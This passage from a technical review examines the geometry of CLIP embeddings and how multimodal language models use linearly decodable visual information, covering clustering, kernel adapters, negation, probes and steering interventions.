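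The position of the shells is more informative. Levi and Gilboa define an image's *conformity* as its average cosine similarity to all other images. Common scenes have high conformity and lie closer to the mean direction than unusual ones. Levi and Gilboa suggest that this limits the harm from false negatives, which are captions in a batch that fit an image but belong to another. A common scene has many false negatives, and near the mean its scores with different captions differ less. When they moved the image shell towards or away from the origin, the contrastive loss was lowest close to the shell's actual position.

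The reported correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and the cosine with the mean vector is almost a mathematical identity. For vectors of length one, the average of the dot products $x\cdot x_j$ is the dot product of $x$ with the average of the $x_j$. A linear probe can therefore measure how common a picture is, so the geometric study has found a linear feature. Its practical lesson for other linear methods is to subtract each modality's mean and allow for unequal variance before comparing directions.

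### Clusters on the sphere

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, do both before they look for clusters. They subtract the mean, rescale the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, and set their length back to one. They then describe the resulting points $u$ as a mixture of $K$ clusters with the density

$$
p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,C(\kappa_k)\,e^{\kappa_k\,m_k\cdot u}.
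$$

Here $m_k$ is the center of cluster $k$, $\pi_k$ is its share of the data, $\kappa_k$ is its tightness, and $C(\kappa_k)$ makes each cluster's probabilities add up to one. The fitting procedure alternates between computing the probability that each embedding belongs to each cluster and using these probabilities to update the centers, shares and tightness. It needs no labels, but someone has to name the clusters afterwards from typical images or captions.

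The probabilities can also describe an image, as an alternative to SpLiCE's weighted words. Yu and colleagues report that this method had the highest semantic relevance of those they compared, 0.673, and was 13 times as fast as the runner-up. SpLiCE can give a photograph high weights for both "dog" and "beach", but cluster probabilities must add up to one, so a higher probability for "dog" leaves less for "beach".

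In high dimensions, each image usually belongs almost wholly to one cluster, so its description becomes a category rather than a list of ingredients. For example, if the members of a cluster in 512 dimensions have an average cosine of 0.5 with its center, the fitted $\kappa$ is about 341. Given two such clusters of equal size, an image whose cosine with one center is 0.02 higher than with the other is about 900 times as likely to belong to the closer cluster.

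The borders between clusters are also flat. The logarithm of each term in the sum is a constant plus $\kappa_k\,m_k\cdot u$, so the log-odds between two clusters are linear in $u$, as they are between two captions in CLIP. The mixture adds a total density, which is high near any of the centers and low elsewhere, and which no single direction can measure. This density helps detect images or captions unlike the reference data. When the detector was set to accept 95% of normal inputs, the share of foreign inputs it wrongly accepted fell from 67.8% to 48.0% on COCO, and from 75.1% to 33.5% on rare concepts alone.

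### Comparing with stored examples

Kernel methods drop the cluster centers and compare a new embedding with labeled examples directly. Tip-Adapter, a method for adapting CLIP to a task with a few images per category, adds a term to the zero-shot score of category $k$:

$$
s_k(x)=t\,w_k\cdot x+a\sum_{i\in k}e^{-b(1-x\cdot x_i)}.
$$

The sum runs over the stored images of that category. With $b=5$, a stored image at a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.61 and one at 0.5 contributes 0.08, so close examples dominate. ProKeR, a later method, fits a kernel regression to all the examples and penalises departures from CLIP's zero-shot predictions. Concept activation regions use kernels for interpretation, training a classifier to learn which part of the space contains examples of a concept, whereas a linear probe would learn one side of a hyperplane.

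A kernel classifier's region can consist of separate pieces, which suits concepts like "three", whose direction in many encoders differs between fingers and digits. But the region covers only the pieces that have examples. Far from every example, all the terms in the sum are close to zero, so the classifier has almost no basis for a prediction. A direction still gives a prediction there, which is sometimes right. The main benefit of kernel methods is accuracy with little data. They explain a decision by listing similar pictures, which helps a person judge that decision but doesn't describe how the encoder stores the concept.

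### "Not" as a region

"Not a cat" fits dogs, apples and nearly everything else, so a single point seems an odd way to represent it. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) claim to prove that no single vector can represent it. They suppose that some vector scores every picture without a cat above a threshold and every picture with a cat below it, with a gap between the two. One vector can't closely resemble many unrelated pictures at once, so the threshold can't be positive.

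A linear probe's threshold can be negative. Suppose pictures of cats have a dot product of at least 0.5 with some "cat" direction and all other pictures have 0. With the opposite direction, cat pictures score −0.5 or lower and the others still score 0, so a threshold of −0.25 picks out the pictures without cats. Reversing the signs of a linear probe for cats therefore gives a probe for their absence. CLIP has trouble with "not" because its text encoder doesn't produce this opposite vector.

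The method itself doesn't depend on the proof. For a caption like "a dog but not on grass", a language model first splits off the two positive parts, and CLIP embeds them as $e_a$ (dog) and $e_n$ (grass). Around each vector, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues draw a cap, the part of the sphere where the cosine with that vector is at least $t$. The caption corresponds to the region inside the dog cap and outside the grass cap. To score images, they use the direction at the middle of this region:

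$$
d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,e_a-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,e_n}{\sin\theta},
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors and $\alpha$ is the angle whose cosine is $t$.

The region therefore reduces to a single direction, and the score is a weighted difference of two ordinary CLIP scores. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8 and $t$ is 0.9, the score is 1.16 times the dog score minus 0.21 times the grass score. The best values of $t$ were between 0.90 and 0.95. At 0.95, the grass score in this example would have almost no weight, and for less similar texts its weight would be positive, which favors grass.

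Retrieval improved in all seven models tested. The table shows how often the right COCO image was among the first five results.

| Model | Query without negation | Query with negation | Query with negation, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.8% | 47.9% | 55.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 57.8% | 55.0% | 58.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 68.7% | 57.2% | 68.9% |

The new score does about as well on negated queries as the old one does on queries without negation. Deleting "but not on grass" would probably work nearly as well, since the remaining words still describe the right image. Most of the gain in retrieval may therefore come from the language model that splits the caption rather than from the geometry.

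## Whether multimodal language models use what linear probes find

Multimodal language models sometimes call a blue banana yellow even when a linear probe can decode "blue" from their internal vectors. They also answer some questions correctly when linear probes on the image vectors fail. Probe accuracy therefore measures what an analyst can decode from a model, but doesn't show what information the model uses to answer.

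### How an image enters a language model

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector and processes these vectors in sequence. Most multimodal language models add image vectors to the same sequence. An encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP computes a vector $h_i$ for each patch, and a small connector $P$ maps each one into the language model's input space. The model then computes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as

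$$
p(a\mid \text{image},q)=f\big(a\mid P(h_1),\dots,P(h_n),\,e(q)\big),
$$

where $e(q)$ stands for the vectors of the question's words. The language model usually receives the patch vectors, not the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions, so it can use details that the embedding has lost.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained a single linear layer to connect a frozen image encoder to GPT-J, a frozen language model that had processed only text. The table shows how well GPT-J then described pictures. The caption score measures overlap with human-written captions, and the last column gives accuracy on questions about photographs after GPT-J had seen four worked examples.

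| Image encoder | Trained on | Caption score | Animal named correctly | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | images alone | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | nothing (random weights) | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |

A version that also trained the image encoder and extra layers inside GPT-J scored 47.5 on captions and 41.5% on questions, so training only the single layer lowered the scores little. But the questions are a weak test, because GPT-J answered 37.0% of them correctly without any picture. Besides being trained differently, the encoders supplied different numbers of vectors per picture, 144 for CLIP and two for the NF-ResNet.

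The process as a whole is still non-linear, because the linear connector feeds into GPT-J's non-linear layers. If the connector loses no information, a property that CLIP stores in a non-linear code reaches GPT-J in an equally non-linear code, and those layers can decode it. The result shows that a linear map can make CLIP's vectors usable to a language model, but it doesn't show that every concept in them corresponds to a direction.

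Many later models use a small MLP as the connector. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained one with 50 million parameters for GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. Adding the pictures raised the model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions, from 42.3% to 56.8%. A linear probe on the connector's output separated an object's patches from the background with an AUC of 0.96, so the objects were linearly decodable before the language model processed them. The language model's 78 layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. But on a test about the reflectance of surfaces, adding the picture lowered accuracy by 14.1 points.

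### Bongard problems

In a Bongard problem, the solver sees some pictures that follow a rule and some that don't, and must decide which group a new picture belongs to. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) uses two sets of these problems with photographs, OpenWorld and HOI (human–object interactions). Each problem has six pictures that follow a rule, such as "a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle", six that don't, and one query picture. Guessing would be right half the time.

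To measure how well the image vectors support the task, they

1. averaged the encoder's patch vectors for each picture and rescaled the result to length one,
2. averaged the six pictures in each group to get two centroids, $c_P$ and $c_N$,
3. assigned the query picture to the group whose centroid had the higher cosine with it.

They call the accuracy of this procedure the *linear separability ceiling*. They then had eight models solve the same problems in words. Each model received four prompt layouts, each with and without a request to reason step by step. The table gives the probe's accuracy and the range of the model's own accuracy over these eight prompts.

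| Model | OpenWorld: probe | OpenWorld: answers | HOI: probe | HOI: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 84.0% | 52.4–80.6% | 71.9% | 51.5–59.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0% | 62.4–84.2% | 62.7% | 53.4–67.2% |
| Gemma3 4B | 89.8% | 50.2–83.0% | 74.1% | 50.4–63.9% |
| Gemma3 27B | 88.6% | 54.6–93.2% | 73.4% | 52.2–76.2% |
| InternVL3 14B | 70.2% | 55.8–80.6% | 65.1% | 52.0–64.2% |
| InternVL3 78B | 75.6% | 64.4–88.4% | 66.1% | 54.0–66.5% |
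| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8% | 51.2–92.2% | 72.2% | 50.4–70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8% | 89.2–93.6% | 72.1% | 76.0–80.2% |

The models' answers clearly beat the probe, given the reported margins of error, in only about 24 of the 128 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Qwen2.5-VL 72B accounts for 14 of those. Vompa and colleagues conclude that most models have an "alignment gap", meaning that they make poor use of their own visual representations when reasoning.

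The gap between the models and the probe depends heavily on the prompt. Six of the eight models exceed the probe on OpenWorld when each is given its best prompt. Gemma3 27B's score falls from 93.2% to 54.6% when the query picture is moved from last to first. The encoder's vectors are the same in both cases, so the language model must cause the difference.

Some of the failures may be superficial. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that probes can recover the right answer from a text-only model whose output is biased towards certain answers, and that the gap between probe and output accuracy doesn't indicate a deeper failure if recalibrating the output would close it. A model that named the same group for every query would score about 50% here, no matter how well it had compared the pictures.

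### Pixtral, Qwen and the last layer

Vompa and colleagues also applied their probe to the image vectors in the language model's last layer. With one of the layouts, two successful models differed on OpenWorld. The separability of Pixtral's vectors rose from 76.0% at the encoder to 88.0% in the last layer, and the model answered correctly 79.4% of the time, or 84.2% with written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, separability fell from 86.8% to 74.8%, but the model answered correctly 93.6% of the time, slightly more often than people (91.0%). Vompa and colleagues infer that Pixtral refines its visual representations until a linear rule suffices, while Qwen applies a non-linear rule to representations that remain hard to separate.

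The last layer can't support this inference. When a language model of this type writes its answer, it uses the image positions through the inputs to each layer. The last layer's output at an image position feeds into no further layer, so it can't affect the answer. Qwen's 74.8% is therefore compatible with a linear rule applied to an earlier, more separable layer. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of questions about documents, found that answers were most linearly decodable in intermediate layers.

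Pixtral's improvement also depends on the order of the pictures. When the query picture came first, the last-layer probe scored 75.0% or 76.2%, no better than the probe at the encoder. Each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the query can draw on the twelve examples only when it comes after them. The 88.0% may reflect a comparison Pixtral had already made, rather than a clearer representation of the picture itself.

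Tuning Phi gives better evidence about whether the model uses what the probe finds. The encoder probe stays at about 84% on OpenWorld and 72% on HOI in every row of this table.

| Version of Phi | OpenWorld: answers | OpenWorld: last-layer probe | HOI: answers | HOI: last-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 76.4% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Postfix tuning | 94.2% | 77.4% | 63.2% | 60.9% |
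| LoRA | 92.2% | 74.8% | 78.6% | 63.6% |
| LoRA with separability loss | 95.6% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 82.0% |

Postfix tuning leaves Phi's weights unchanged and adds an instruction and 100 learned vectors after the prompt. Because these additions come after the images, they can't change the image vectors. The rise from 59.0% to 94.2% therefore shows that Phi's image vectors already contained the information OpenWorld requires, in a form that Phi's existing layers could use. On HOI, which depends on relations between people and objects, postfix tuning fell well short of the encoder probe. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, improved Phi much more on that task.

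The last row adds a loss that pulls the query's last-layer vector towards the centroid of its own group. On HOI, this made the last layer 18.4 points more separable but improved the answers by only 0.6 points. Phi's accuracy on ScienceQA's science questions fell from 87.4% to 79.7% after tuning on HOI without the extra loss, and to 73.8% with it. But the extra loss raised Pixtral's accuracy at choosing Winoground captions from 43.5% to 54.75%.

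### Why the ceiling is not a ceiling

Despite the name, a linear classifier could do better than the probe, and the literal ceiling would be 100%. Each problem has only thirteen pictures, and their vectors have far more than thirteen dimensions, so by Cover's counting argument some hyperplane will almost always put all thirteen on the correct side. The practical question is whether one can find a good hyperplane without knowing the query's label, and comparing centroids is only one way to look for it.

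Classifying pictures by group centroids is crude because it ignores how much each direction varies within a group. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 in pictures that follow the rule and −1 in the others, while the second varies at random with a standard deviation of 10. With six pictures in each group, the centroids differ by 2 in the first coordinate and typically by almost 6 in the second. Ignoring the rescaling to length one, the irrelevant second coordinate decides most cases. A linear classifier that had learned from other problems to ignore that coordinate would make no mistakes.

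Averaging over patches also puts probes at a disadvantage. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists the five visual concepts in its dataset with the largest gaps between a multimodal model and probes on averaged image vectors. The model was right at least 93% of the time on these concepts, while a nearest-centroid probe and a trained linear probe reached at most 67%. The paper presents them as cases of non-linear decoding, but three of the concepts describe a part of a person, such as the hair or skin, which covers only a few patches. The paper also suggests that averaging may dilute the information the model reads from those patches.

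Finally, the probe is linear only within a single problem. Its score multiplies the query's vector by centroids computed from the examples, so it is not linear in all thirteen pictures' vectors taken together. A fixed linear probe on the thirteen concatenated vectors would give the query the same weights in every problem and couldn't adapt to the rule. A language model therefore has to compare the pictures non-linearly even to match the supposed linear ceiling.

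A model can therefore beat the probe even if its image vectors don't require a non-linear readout. If a model does worse than the probe, it is failing to use information that even this crude rule can extract.

### Changing the directions in LLaVA-NeXT

A direct way to test whether a model uses what a probe finds is to alter the model's internal vectors and observe its answers. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Line of Sight* with LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which connects a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna through a two-layer MLP. They first averaged the vectors at all image positions in a layer and trained linear probes on the averages to predict the image's ImageNet category. Probes at layers throughout the language model did about as well as linear classifiers on good image encoders.

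For the intervention, they took random pairs of categories $A$ and $B$ and computed the difference between their average vectors,

$$
s=\bar h_B-\bar h_A.
$$

They added a multiple of $s$ at every image position while the model described a picture of $A$. Another language model graded how far the description had moved towards $B$ and how coherent it was, and human raters largely agreed with its grades. The edits moved the descriptions towards $B$ while keeping some of the original scene. For example, the model described a picnic when it was shown hay bales on a farm and steered towards "pizza".

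Edits in later layers had less effect. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image positions in a layer to zero, descriptions became incoherent if the layer was early but stayed coherent if it came after layer 12. They conclude that the image information has moved to the text positions by then. Coherence is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also be coherent, but the smaller effect of later edits supports their conclusion too. If they are right, the late layers clearly contain decodable but unused information, since probes can still decode the category from image vectors that no longer affect the description.

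The directions for pictures differ from those for words. Rajaram and colleagues built steering vectors from category names, using either the weights with which the model scores output words or its internal vectors for the names. Both kinds steered the model no better than random vectors. The team also trained sparse autoencoders on five layers and had people inspect 25 features from each. The share of features that responded to the same concept in pictures and text rose with depth, so the two kinds of representation overlap most in the later layers, where editing image vectors has the least effect. Training on pictures also doesn't seem to make a model's representations of text more visual. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models program code that draws shapes. Linear probes for the number of shapes were about equally accurate on Qwen2.5-VL and on its text-only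 counterpart.

About 20 sparse features were enough to reproduce most of a steering vector's effect. Adversarial changes to a picture, which alter the answer by slightly adjusting many pixels, instead changed hundreds of features at once, with no visible connection to the old or the new answer. The model's output can therefore change in ways that a short list of interpretable directions doesn't describe.

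### What an intervention proves

Suppose two coordinates of a vector are equal for all natural pictures, but the later layers use only the first. A probe can read a property perfectly from the second coordinate, even though changing it has no effect on the output. Changing the first coordinate does affect the output. An intervention can therefore show which coordinate the later layers use, because it breaks the correlation between the two.

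A successful edit still reveals little about the form of the later computation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect of adding $\alpha v$ to a vector $h$ as

$$
o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha\,J(h)\,v,
$$

where $o$ is the model's output and $J(h)$ contains its derivatives with respect to $h$. Any smooth network behaves like this for small $\alpha$, however non-linear it is. If the output is the product $h_1h_2$, for instance, raising $h_1$ raises the output wherever $h_2$ is positive and lowers it wherever $h_2$ is negative. An experiment confined to the first kind of input would suggest a simple linear feature. The direction isn't unique either, because adding to $v$ any vector $u$ with $J(h)\,u=0$ has the same effect.

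A failed edit is just as ambiguous. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which examines text models, reports that adding a difference of averages fails for concepts that an MLP probe can read but a linear probe can't, even though the model may still use those concepts.

The choice of direction matters too. Savietto and colleagues, whose hue vectors form a warped loop, also used color vectors for interventions. For unit vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$, they replaced each image vector $h$ by

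$$
h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B,
$$

which moves the amount of color $A$ in $h$ onto color $B$. With this edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue. Across three models, Savietto and colleagues found that vectors from class averages steered better than vectors from trained probes. That fits the distinction between the direction in which a concept moves an embedding and the direction that best detects it.

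### Where the color of a blue banana gets lost

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied ten multimodal models with 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors. Linear probes detected the color with an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each language model, and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence was about the same whether the model named the color in the picture or the object's usual color.

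To test whether the models use color information in their vectors, they gave nine of them a picture of a blue banana but replaced the vectors in one layer with those from a run on a yellow banana. Between 60% and 84% of answers changed from the visible color to the usual one. This is unsurprising, because replacing every vector in a layer is close to showing the model a different picture, and it doesn't show that color lies along a direction. The experiment is better evidence of where the color information is. In most models, replacing only the vectors at image positions had nearly the full effect, whereas replacing those at text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

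Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* that swapping internal states between runs changes the answer only when the swap is made in late layers, although the relevant evidence can be decoded from earlier layers. Both findings could hold if visual information influences the model from the image positions at first and reaches the position that produces the answer only in the late layers.

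### Linear and non-linear edits

A straight-line edit can pass through vectors that no natural input produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an edit that follows a curve through the average vectors for successive values, such as the days of the week. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the curved path shifted the answer through the days in order, while the straight path made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. Over four tasks, outputs along the straight path were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those along the curved path.

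They found the same in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Along the straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, while along the curve it moved smoothly uphill. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve's advantage is in the intermediate steps. A curve may be unnecessary for turning a red object blue, but moving an object gradually across a scene may require one. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports that edits based on a polynomial kernel outperform linear ones in text models, especially for concepts whose vectors lie on strongly curved surfaces.

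Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared two edits meant to help multimodal models get more colors right. The linear edit adds the average difference between pictures with altered and ordinary colors. Because this average covers many colors, it can't represent "blue", and probably represents something like "unusual color". The other edit uses a sparse autoencoder to strengthen 50 features associated with the altered pictures and weaken 50 associated with the ordinary ones. It is non-linear because the change depends on which features are active in a given picture. The table shows accuracy on 293 test pictures, using the best layer for each method.

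| Model | No edit | Linear edit | Sparse-feature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The sparse-feature edit is ahead by two pictures in LLaVA-v1.5 and one in InternVL2, but behind by four in Qwen2-VL. These differences are too small to favor either method.
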